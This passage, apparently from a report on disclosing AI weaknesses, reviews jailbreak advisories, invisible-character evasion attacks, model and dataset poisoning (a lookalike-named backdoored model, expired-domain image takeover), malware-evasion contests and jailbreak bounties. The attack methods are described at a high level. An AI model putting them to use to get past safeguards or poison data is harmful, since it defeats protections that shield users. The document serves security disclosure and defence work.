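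The models seem to share a weakness, but its cause is unclear. The companies trained their models separately, so there was no common code to repair. They may have used similar training methods or similar examples of what to refuse, or the jailbreaks may exploit something that any model learns from large amounts of human writing. Each explanation would suggest a different repair, and outsiders could not tell which was correct.

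Most of the companies had 50 days' notice. Meta had 38, and X, which CERT/CC listed as the maker of Grok, had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry among the companies notified. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and altered their services, but six of the seven company entries contain no statement, so readers can't match the claimed changes to particular chatbots.

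Only DeepSeek's reply appears in full. The company had concluded that the "internal parameters" its model seemed to reveal were made up, not leaked. It therefore called the report a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", although the text of the note lists DeepSeek as affected by both. DeepSeek seems to have accepted that the jailbreak worked and denied only that it was a vulnerability, a position for which the status field had no option.

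CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be low severity on their own, because the harm depends on what someone does with the answers, but it thought the number of affected services increased the risk. Neither note cites a CVE ID or gives a dated version of any model, so outsiders couldn't later check whether a fix had lasted.

Through the notes, the finders got help that most people who report jailbreaks don't get. An independent organisation tested Kuszmar's method, told the developer about it and published a result that named him. For the second note, one report to CERT/CC reached seven companies.

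### Text that looks normal to people

A similar disclosure to many companies at once began with an academic paper. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that changes nobody can see in a text can make language systems misread it. Computers store each character as a number, and a model works from these numbers rather than from the text a person sees on the screen. Some numbers stand for characters that are invisible, look the same as other characters, or change the order in which text is displayed.

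In one example, a person reads an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored in reverse order. A translation system translated the instruction into French with account 4321. In another, a system for detecting abusive comments rated an insult 96.8% likely to be toxic. After Boucher and colleagues made invisible changes to the insult, the rating fell to 8.2%.

Boucher and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the best places for these changes. It starts with random alterations, keeps those that do the most damage, combines and varies them, and repeats. The attacker needs only the system's outputs, not its weights. One change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three could make most of them useless. They tested both open models and paid services, including systems from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google. Every system was vulnerable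 to at least three of the four types of change.

This is evasion, but it is easier to defend against than the painted truck. A short program can delete invisible characters or replace lookalikes before the text reaches the model. Boucher and colleagues compared this to the input cleaning that ordinary applications need, and were surprised that so many developers had neglected it. They also suggested displaying the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition, so that the model receives what a person would see.

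Each of these defences has drawbacks. Persian and several Indian languages use some of the invisible characters in normal spelling, so a filter that deleted them everywhere would damage legitimate text. Character recognition takes extra computing time and makes mistakes. Still, a developer could describe such a filter in an advisory, give its release date and let customers test it. A CVE record for this weakness would have been much more practical than one for gradient descent.

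Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, writes that he and his colleagues notified the makers of all the affected products before publishing, to give them time to make repairs. They also disclosed Trojan Source, a closely related attack that uses the same kind of characters to make program code look harmless to a human reviewer. The two disclosures are useful to compare because the attacks were similar and many of the recipients were large technology companies.

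The 99-day coordinated disclosure of Trojan Source led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code-sharing sites. Trojan Source also received two CVE IDs, both for the Unicode standard that the affected programs share. Boucher's summary of his thesis mentions defences for the language systems but no patches, and the attacks on them apparently never received a CVE ID.

The makers of language systems may still have acted, since hosted services can change without any announcement. Google, for example, may have changed its search engine. In the 2021 paper, Boucher and colleagues report that a search for "The meaning of life" with 250 invisible characters added returned nothing, which they describe as the result before disclosure. But at the time of the thesis, Boucher could still use hidden characters to manipulate the results of major commercial search engines.

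The researchers also had to use a different reporting system for almost every company. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, describes in-house web forms, outside bounty platforms, ordinary email and a mailing list that required a particular kind of encryption. Governments that offered to help preferred another platform.

The post warns that commercial bounty programmes and platforms for coordinating several vendors have conflicting incentives, which could be dangerous. A bounty programme generally works for one company, which wants the finder to stay quiet until it has finished dealing with the weakness, while a coordinator needs the finder to share the details with that company's competitors. If the weakness affects nearly every language system, a finder who accepts the first company's terms may be unable to warn the others.

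### Jailbreak reports that went unanswered

Boucher and his colleagues published their findings, but some reports of serious jailbreaks become known only because the finder later complains about how the company handled them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one such report, which Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025. The report covered a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

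Barton-Cooper sent the report to xAI's safety address for problems with its models, because the company's bounty excludes them. He received only an automated reply. The company may have read the report and quietly blocked the method, or nobody may have opened it. He had no reference number, deadline or public record to point to, and publishing the method to get the company's attention would have been irresponsible.

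Google also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and receives no acknowledgement. The buttons are adequate for reporting a single rude answer, but not for reporting a method that works on a hundred different questions, because a reviewer would see only one bad answer at a time.

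Google has said that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. The two positions are compatible, since a company can often stop a reported method within days without knowing how to stop the next one. A quick block is still worth having if the method helps people make weapons.

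Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. His contacts make it easier to get developers to listen, but he and Barton-Cooper report that developers still dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying, since a written acknowledgement could help someone prove that the company knew about a danger. This is speculation about motives, and understaffed safety teams could also explain the lack of replies.

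Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In 2026, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after Anthropic launched it, reportedly because of one such jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an unpaid programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks against that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Its programme for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons remains closed, and participants cannot discuss even resolved findings without consent. From this contrast, Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure led Anthropic to be more open about cyber jailbreaks.

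A better reason for some of that difference is that a leaked jailbreak for chemical weapons could do more lasting harm than one for cyberattacks. A company can repair the software that a cyberattack would exploit, but no similar fix would protect people from a toxin.

### Poisoned data and models

Public evidence of poisoning is usually a research paper, and sometimes a deleted file. In 2023 Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it gave a false answer about who first walked on the moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI, and published an account of the experiment. Hugging Face disabled the page with the misleading name.

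Removing the page stopped new downloads, but anyone who had already downloaded the model kept a working copy. A CVE record could have given those users a name to search for and a way to identify the file. MITRE later added the experiment to ATLAS as a case study, but a scanning tool can't use that entry to find the file.

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files and warns users about dangerous ones. These scans check mainly for code that would run when someone opens the file. They would probably miss the false answer Mithril put in its model's weights, because the numbers in a poisoned model don't look obviously different from those in a clean one.

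Companies that build products around such files face the same difficulty. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, CERT/CC's list of problems its analysts have met, points out that developers may include a model in a product as an opaque object, which they can't examine by reading source code or with most analysis tools. The contractor could have inspected its vehicle model for months without noticing that it missed trucks with a yellow square.

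Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that some of the domain names on these lists had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different pictures to anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. They poisoned no data themselves, but told the maintainers and recommended publishing a hash of each picture so that users could detect a replacement.

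This is close to an ordinary disclosure, with a maintainer to notify and a specific repair. However, websites often resize or compress their pictures for innocent reasons, and a strict hash check would discard those pictures too. The repair also works only if the pictures were clean when the maintainer computed the hashes. If the pictures with yellow squares were already on the public website by then, they would have passed the contractor's check.

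Mithril and Carlini's team were both demonstrating what an attacker could do. Real attackers would not announce their work, and the people who discovered it might have little reason to either. A company that found a backdoor in its training data could delete the bad examples, retrain and tell nobody.

### Ownership, reproduction and repair

Many companies receiving these reports are new to the process. CERT/CC writes that inexperienced vendors often go through something like the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance. It based this observation partly on its work with internet-connected devices, so some of the trouble with AI companies is probably ordinary inexperience that will pass.

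Disputes over who is responsible may last longer. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between AI security and established disclosure practice, lists three problems as harder than the rest: getting the right organisation to take ownership of a vulnerability, protecting the intellectual property in models and data, and working out what information people need to generalise from one report to other systems. Protecting intellectual property makes the other two problems worse. An investigator would need to see the training data to find out whether a backdoor came from a public dataset or from the contractor's own pictures, but the contractor might regard that data as a trade secret, and its customer might regard it as a military secret.

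Confirming a report is also harder when the analyst can test only from outside. CERT/CC notes that people can observe an AI system's inputs and outputs, but its internal operations remain difficult to interpret, even for the developers. An analyst who can't see why an attack works has to judge a repair by repeating the attack. If a jailbreak used to work 30% of the time, it would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time even without a repair, so the analyst would need at least nine straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. For a jailbreak that worked 5% of the time, the analyst would need 59. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the wording stays the same, though a real attacker would certainly change it.

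There is no agreement on what a repair should achieve. CERT/CC reports that people in the AI community are not always clear about what they expect from disclosure policies or what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. Proofpoint, for example, treated the matter as settled once customers could hide the scores, while any model trained by gradient descent remains vulnerable under CERT/CC's note on that method. A developer could reasonably aim for something in between, such as publishing a test which shows that the reported attack and a stated number of variants now fail.

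*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes calling a model's failures "flaws" when they fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability, and giving them a separate disclosure process. This might have helped with DeepSeek, which could have acknowledged a flaw without conceding that it was a vulnerability. But a separate term could also give companies a respectable reason to send reports of evasion and poisoning to a team that never publishes anything.

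Even an agreed repair may not reach every user. CERT/CC notes that AI systems can be hard to update when they depend on a particular version of another company's model. If the maker of the car-park model published improved weights, an operator whose equipment had been tested only with the old weights might keep using those for years. The operator would have no CVE record or scanner result showing that the printed pattern still opened the barrier.

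## Contests and paid trials that asked for model-level weaknesses

Some organisations have asked outsiders for the kinds of reports that standing bounties and CVE rules leave out. They set up a model, defined what would count as a failure, and usually offered prizes. In most of the trials with published results, participants found many failures. The trials differed much more in what happened to the findings afterwards.

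### Getting malware past a classifier

In August 2019, the security company Endgame, which later became part of Elastic, opened a competition with MRG Effitas and VMRay. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and three open-source classifiers, including their weights. They had to alter each program so that it was classified as harmless but still worked. This is harder than fooling an image classifier, because a slight alteration can stop a program from running. The winner would get an expensive graphics card if they published their method.

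One contestant, Jakub Debski of the security company ESET, provisionally scored 133 out of 150, according to the company's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*. The scores are weak evidence about commercial products. Endgame had adjusted the classifiers to catch all 50 original programs, which made two of the three flag more than half of all harmless files. Classifiers that flag so many files should be harder to evade, but these had comparatively little training data and no lists of known files to supplement them.

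Shortly before the contest, researchers at Skylight Cyber evaded a commercial detector made by Cylance. CERT/CC published a note about the weakness, but it never received a CVE ID (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

The 2020 contest added a track for people to submit their own classifiers. About 60 people registered, but only five got a working program past any classifier, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). For the last five days, the contest's software wrongly accepted programs that crashed. The organiser noticed only after the apparent winner had submitted the required description of his method, and the first prize went to another team. Requiring contestants to publish their methods therefore helped check the results as well as spread them.

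The organiser also ran ten of the original programs through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial scanners. On average, 79% of the scanners detected the originals, and 62% detected the winning team's altered versions. An ordinary packaging tool, unrelated to machine learning, lowered the rate to 53%. The winning attack had some effect on real products, but criminals already had simpler ways to evade more scanners.

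In 2021 more than 120 people registered, and six contestants' classifiers qualified as targets. *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), by the network security company CUJO AI, reports that the best of these classifiers let through less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. The top attackers still got between 25 and 32 programs past every classifier. This was possible because an attacker can fail thousands of times and needs only one version of each program to succeed. In a new track on phishing pages, four contestants achieved perfect scores against classifiers that CUJO AI had built for the contest.

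According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the company changed its phishing classifiers before the 2022 contest, and the 2021 attacks stopped working. This is a rare public example of a developer using published evasion attacks to test a repair. Contestants found other attacks, so the example doesn't show that the new classifiers were secure.

### Flaw reports on OLMo

Success was easy to judge in the evasion contests, because a program either ran undetected or didn't, but it is harder to say when a chatbot has failed. In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) invited people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, to find flaws in its open language model, OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund.

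Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, so a finder needs a statement to compare it with. Ai2 supplied one in OLMo's model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. The organisers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, which gave participants a lot to disprove.

A panel from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with the model card. It sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they gave a single example of a known type of failure. Many participants came from ordinary computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability, and some were annoyed to have their reports sent back.

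During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 reward for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted so many single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them by evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but he learned to collect better evidence. He left with $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. Excluding that bonus, the total payout could have covered at most twelve $500 awards, so at most about 6% of the reports earned one.

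Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, although its model card seemed to support this use. Ai2 changed the card to exclude legal advice. The change warns users who read the card but does not stop the model from answering legal questions.

The panel also found a fault in how Ai2's filter, WildGuard, was connected to OLMo. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Some reports that seemed to concern the model were therefore partly about an application-level weakness, which a programmer could fix.

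### Why one failure is not enough

Suppose the maker of the car-park model says it mislabels 5% of trucks. One photograph of a mislabelled truck is consistent with that claim, and so are 25 if the tester took 500 photographs of trucks and sent in only the failures.

Now suppose the tester chooses 20 trucks in advance, puts the same printed pattern on each, and reports every result. If the pattern had no effect, the model would mislabel one truck on average. The chance of four or more errors would be

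P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ (20 choose k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k), summed over k = 0 to 3,

which is about 1.6%, assuming that the errors are independent. Four errors in 20 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the pattern works.

The evidence is much weaker if the tester tried 100 patterns on 20 trucks each and reported only the best one. Even if none of the patterns had any effect, there would be about an 80% chance of seeing four or more errors with at least one of them. The tester can solve this by testing the best pattern again on 20 new trucks.

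At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts. The panel's spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. McGregor and colleagues wanted participants to be able to label each answer as safe or unsafe, which would have made it easier to count failures.

The right sample depends on what the finder claims. Showing that a model handles trucks badly requires many trucks, but a claim that a pattern always gets one particular truck through the barrier needs repeated photographs of that truck. Cattell and colleagues make a similar distinction for spam filters. Reporting one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may not matter much, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. A strict requirement for many different examples could exclude an attack that works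 perfectly in the one case a criminal cares about.

### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic wanted a rarer kind of finding, a universal jailbreak. It had built classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude model, and it first tested a prototype in a private bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to seek answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

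One report had appeared to succeed only because a software flaw let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. As with OLMo, people looking for weaknesses in a model had found a fault in the code around it. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, which probably made it harder to jailbreak.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows the same number of people passing the first question, which suggests that the count excludes anyone who failed it. Four participants answered all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another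 borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

After the private bounty, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The public test supports this criticism. Two of the four successful entrants got detailed answers to every question with methods that Anthropic did not consider universal, and someone trying to make a weapon wouldn't care about the distinction. But Sharma and colleagues reasonably defend their choice on the grounds that the greatest danger comes from people without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't check the answers themselves.

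The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

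Anthropic published the winners' names and a short list of the most effective types of method, but not the full prompts. Its later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes further testing with eight questions and a pass mark of half the unguarded model's score. Readers can use this kind of test to compare versions of the defence, but not to check whether the method that won in February 2025 still works.

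### OpenAI's private campaigns

OpenAI has run similar trials on biological risk, but much less has been published about them. In July 2025 it invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could, by itself, get answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI repeated the design for GPT-5 that September.

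In April 2026, OpenAI listed no fixed reward for using several prompts on GPT-5.5, only smaller awards at its discretion. In July it made the programme permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000. The increase could mean that nobody had won or that OpenAI wanted more applicants, but outsiders can't tell because the announcements don't include the number of participants or valid findings.

OpenAI could publish these totals without revealing any prompts. If 200 skilled people spent a month on GPT-5 and failed, that would be useful evidence about its safeguards, much more so than if five people had tried for an afternoon.

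### The Defense Department's bias bounties

In January 2024, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced two bounties for finding bias in AI systems, starting with language models (Nextgov, *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024). Bias is a model-level weakness that can cause harm without an attacker. In the first bounty, participants gave an open-source chatbot realistic military tasks and looked for answers that favoured or discriminated against legally protected groups.

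The winner, securingdev, gives the most detailed public account in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for the final, so if all the places were filled, there were at least 175 valid findings. The winner submitted 150 findings. Reviewers rejected some because the model had hedged with words such as "likely", rejected others without explaining why, and withdrew their acceptance of several after he asked them to correct the priority.

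He responded by repeating his tests. In one, the chatbot chose the same three of five candidates ten times in a row, which he calculated would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. The chance is actually one in a billion if the choices are random and independent, because there are ten ways to choose three candidates from five and the last nine choices must all match the first.

That result rules out random choice but doesn't prove bias, because the chatbot might have kept choosing the three best-qualified candidates. To show bias, a tester would have to change the candidates' names or sexes, keep their qualifications the same, and see whether the choices changed. The winner described holding other factors constant in his later tests.

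In a related exercise on military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising patient notes and giving medical advice, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). They produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The Defense Department said little about these findings beyond mentioning demographic bias. It also refused to name the models, explaining that it had hidden their identities to avoid influencing the evaluation. That is a good reason to keep the names from testers during the exercise, but it does not justify withholding them from hospitals afterwards.

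The department promised test datasets for evaluating future products and a playbook for running similar exercises. The datasets could be more useful than 800 separate reports, because a buyer could use them to test a new model. But they would help other hospitals only if the department made them public.

### What outsiders could use afterwards

| Trial | Participants | Rewards | Valid findings | What others can use |
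|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion contests, 2019–2022 | About 60 registered in 2020, over 120 in 2021 | A graphics card in 2019 | 196 evasions by the 2021 malware winner alone | Winners' methods; the 2019 models |
| OLMo, 2024 | 495 | $50 or $500, plus a $1,000 bonus | At most 12 at the $500 level | A corrected model card and an open model |
| Anthropic's private bounty | 405 invited, 183 active | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak | A research paper |
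| Anthropic's public test, 2025 | 339 | $55,000 in total | Four entrants answered everything, one with a universal jailbreak | Totals and types of method |
| OpenAI's campaigns, 2025–2026 | Not announced | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not announced | Only the rules |
| Defense Department bias bounty, 2024 | 35 places in the final | Cash, mostly for the top three | At least 175 if all places were filled | The winner's account |
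| Military medicine exercise | Over 200 | None announced | Over 800 possible problems | Totals; test datasets promised |

The evasion contests left the most useful public record. In 2019 winners had to publish to receive the prize, and by 2022 CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) required all contestants to publish their strategies. The team that won the 2020 defence track also described its system in *Against All Odds* (2020). But the methods are scattered across blogs and papers, without shared identifiers or a standard list of affected models, so a security team would have to know about the contest to find them.

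OLMo's record is also useful because anyone can download the model and compare it with its card. Correcting the card doesn't alert people who have already downloaded OLMo. McGregor and colleagues argue that accepted reports should go into a public database like the NVD.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testing is only for show unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, repairs them and checks the repairs. An organisation could do all this privately, as OpenAI may have done. Its users would benefit, but other developers whose models have the same weakness would not learn about it.

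### What the trials left out

The participants chose to take part, and their interests affected what they found. Most reports on OLMo concerned ways around its safeguards, as one would expect at a hacking conference. In a survey after the 2021 evasion contest, half the respondents had a background in information security and 38% in machine learning. A trial with lawyers or truck drivers might have found different problems, so the number of findings of each type doesn't show how common that type is.

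Contest rules also changed how people behaved. In 2020 the evasion contest broke ties in favour of whoever had used the fewest queries, and contestants became noticeably more cautious. In 2022 the organisers removed all limits, and a new face recognition track received 891,640 requests. The organisers had said that an altered face must look identical to the original to earn points, but the final score counted only how confidently the model misidentified it, so contestants had little reason to make their changes hard to see.

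The organisers also chose the targets, which were often models that nobody was selling. Developers can avoid this kind of scrutiny by not holding a trial. In a mid-2025 comparison of seven AI developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed no bounty for model vulnerabilities at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

Poisoning is the largest omission. All the trials in the table gave participants a finished model, so nobody could tamper with its training. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) came closer, with tasks on detecting and reverse-engineering hidden backdoors. Participants did much better than the existing methods the organisers used for comparison. However, the backdoors were in models made for research, so the results don't show whether models in actual use contain any.

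A contest on poisoning itself would be possible. The contractor could publish a set of harmless vehicle pictures, let each entrant alter 50 of them, train a separate model on each entry, and test whether that model missed trucks with the entrant's chosen mark. For a hundred entries, the hundred training runs would be affordable with a small image classifier, but hardly any developer could pay to train a large language model that many times.

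## Reporting systems built for AI flaws

Someone who finds a model-level weakness, in a contest or by accident, has to decide where to report it. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) gave a NIST workshop rough counts totalling more than 100 organisations that keep relevant databases. Only about five deal with vulnerabilities and seven with incidents involving AI or algorithms. The rest include child-safety groups and companies that sell risk data.

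### Twelve systems compared

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems between July 2025 and January 2026 and compared them in the FLARE-AI study. OpenAI runs two, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The other eight cover anyone's AI system. They include CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE ATLAS, Mozilla's 0DIN, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) system is a proposed framework that some governments use internally, so the public can't submit reports to it.

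The forms varied in length and scope. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, 4 of them required, while MITRE's had 53, with 15 required. CISA's had the most required fields, at 18 to 20. The developers' bounty forms covered only vulnerabilities in their own products, CISA's covered security incidents, and the AI Incident Database accepted hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of all kinds.

Of the 12, only Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database accept anonymous reports. Nine have some route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The last two counts make the developers look more open than they are. Both include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bounty programme, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

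The study identifies five design problems. Researchers struggle to find the right channel or learn what will happen to a report. The systems do not clearly define their scope, and they sort flaws into incompatible categories. They also collect different information and often leave out details an engineer needs. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients have no common machine-readable format for passing reports on. Finally, most forms give no guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, so a researcher could commit a crime by attaching evidence.

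Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Finders generally wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the problem. Coordinators wanted to know whether a finder had already published the flaw, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this. The experts came mostly from North America and Europe, and 12 of the 14 academics were at the same universities as members of the research team.

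The team was building its own reporting system, FLARE-AI, to solve these five problems. It included FLARE-AI with the other 12 in its comparison, and FLARE-AI comes out ahead on most of the criteria. The counts are still useful because anyone can check them against the forms. But a team without its own system might have compared other things, such as how often recipients reply or fix the problem.

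### What the registries contain

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it before publication. Most reports are news stories. McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the database, put the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026. Several reports can describe the same event, so the number of incidents is much smaller. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gave a count of 1,140 incidents at one point in 2025. An evasion attack will usually enter the database only after it has harmed someone and a journalist has noticed.

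MITRE runs two collections under the ATLAS name. The public one catalogues attack techniques, with case studies from both real attacks and realistic exercises. A joint project with companies has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has made it easier for outsiders to propose entries.

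The public collection can include cases that CVE handles badly. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes a new case study on the attacks on Ray, whose disputed CVE record many scanners ignored. However, case studies can spread mistakes just as easily as CVE records can. The paper says that hijacked machines and computing time cost users almost $1 billion, whereas Oligo had estimated the value of the hardware.

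The other ATLAS collection is confidential. Anyone can report an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data. MITRE considers the submitter's organisation for membership of this group (MITRE, 2024). Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew that anonymity spares companies from worrying about their reputations (*MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). A company that finds a backdoor in its own training data might well report it to MITRE on these terms, even if it would never publish an advisory. But a car park operator outside the group would learn nothing from the report. MITRE's announcements do not include the number of incidents it has received.

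Liaghati also said that MITRE had deliberately kept the number of required fields low. The following year, Longpre and colleagues counted 15, more than on any other form except CISA's.

AVID is the closest of the three to a CVE list for AI. Its entries are either reports, which describe a single occurrence with evidence, or vulnerabilities, which describe recurring failures. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, the database began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports and added only a handful of reports a year until early 2026, when it relaunched with 277 new reports.

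AVID's *Database* lists 251 reports under the first 253 report numbers for 2026, and few of them seem to have come from people filling in a form. Ninety-three are copies of CVE records, and 88 are results from an automated scanner that tested a single language model. Another 67 describe jailbreaks or prompt injections, most of them apparently from 0DIN. The other three concern exposed databases and a faulty login. None of the 251 titles mentions a fooled image classifier or poisoned training data.

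By 10 March the report numbers had passed 320, partly because AVID had added scans of two more models. Each test in a scan becomes a separate report, so one person with a scanner can add dozens in a day. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people are finding flaws or how many flaws exist.

Majumdar also announced that AVID would stop adding vulnerabilities for the time being, because people had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID now records all new entries as reports. It also narrowed its scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, such as language models and the applications built on them. That makes sense for a small non-profit, since most new products use such models, but it means less coverage of classifiers, the usual targets of evasion.

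### One evasion report, three forms

Suppose the tester finds a printed pattern that makes the published car-park model label trucks as cars. The model labels 19 of 20 trucks correctly without the pattern, but labels 18 of the same 20 as cars with it. No driver is known to have used the pattern to get through a barrier.

The tester could start with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the product, the version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs and the tools used to find the flaw. The tester can write "unknown" for the version or give a release date, which helps when the product is a model. The form accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes, so 40 photographs could average at most 250 kilobytes each unless the tester arranged to send them another way. The tester may use a pseudonym. Unless the tester objects, CERT/CC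 shares their contact details with the vendor and credits them in anything it publishes.

CERT/CC would then try to confirm the attack, contact the maker and decide whether to publish a note. The note could describe the weakness without printing the pattern. The weakness is less certain to get a CVE ID because of the rule on imperfect detection.

MITRE's incident form is more detailed, and Colter and colleagues say it covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. Several of these questions fit the tester's case badly, because there was no attacker and only the tester detected anything. MITRE designed the service for real incidents in systems in use, so it might not accept a test. If it did, only the trusted group would see the anonymised result. The tester could instead propose a public case study, since ATLAS also includes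 realistic exercises.

AVID would probably publish most of the reports it received. It grades them by the strength of their evidence. One photograph of a mislabelled truck would be an "issue", the lowest grade. All 40 photographs, with the error rates, would be a "measurement", and a statistical test could raise the report to a "detection", the highest grade. None of the other registries grades evidence this way, and the approach suits evasion well. AVID's software can also draft a report from a single web address, so a tester who had already published an account online would have little left to write.

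AVID might not accept the model. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts a model's high sensitivity to small changes in its input as a vulnerability, and the printed pattern comes close to that. But AVID is limited to general-purpose AI, and this model only recognises vehicles. AVID may not apply this limit strictly, since one of the CVE records it copied in 2026 concerns Microsoft's face recognition service.

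According to Longpre and colleagues, AVID has no process for warning the affected developer. If the tester reported the flaw to AVID first, any driver could print the pattern before the maker knew about it. The tester would do better to report it to CERT/CC first, then to AVID after the maker has had time to respond.

| | CERT/CC | ATLAS incident sharing | AVID | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
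| Required fields | 13 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Total fields | 23–29 | 53 | 13–19 | 19 |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Process for sharing with other organisations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
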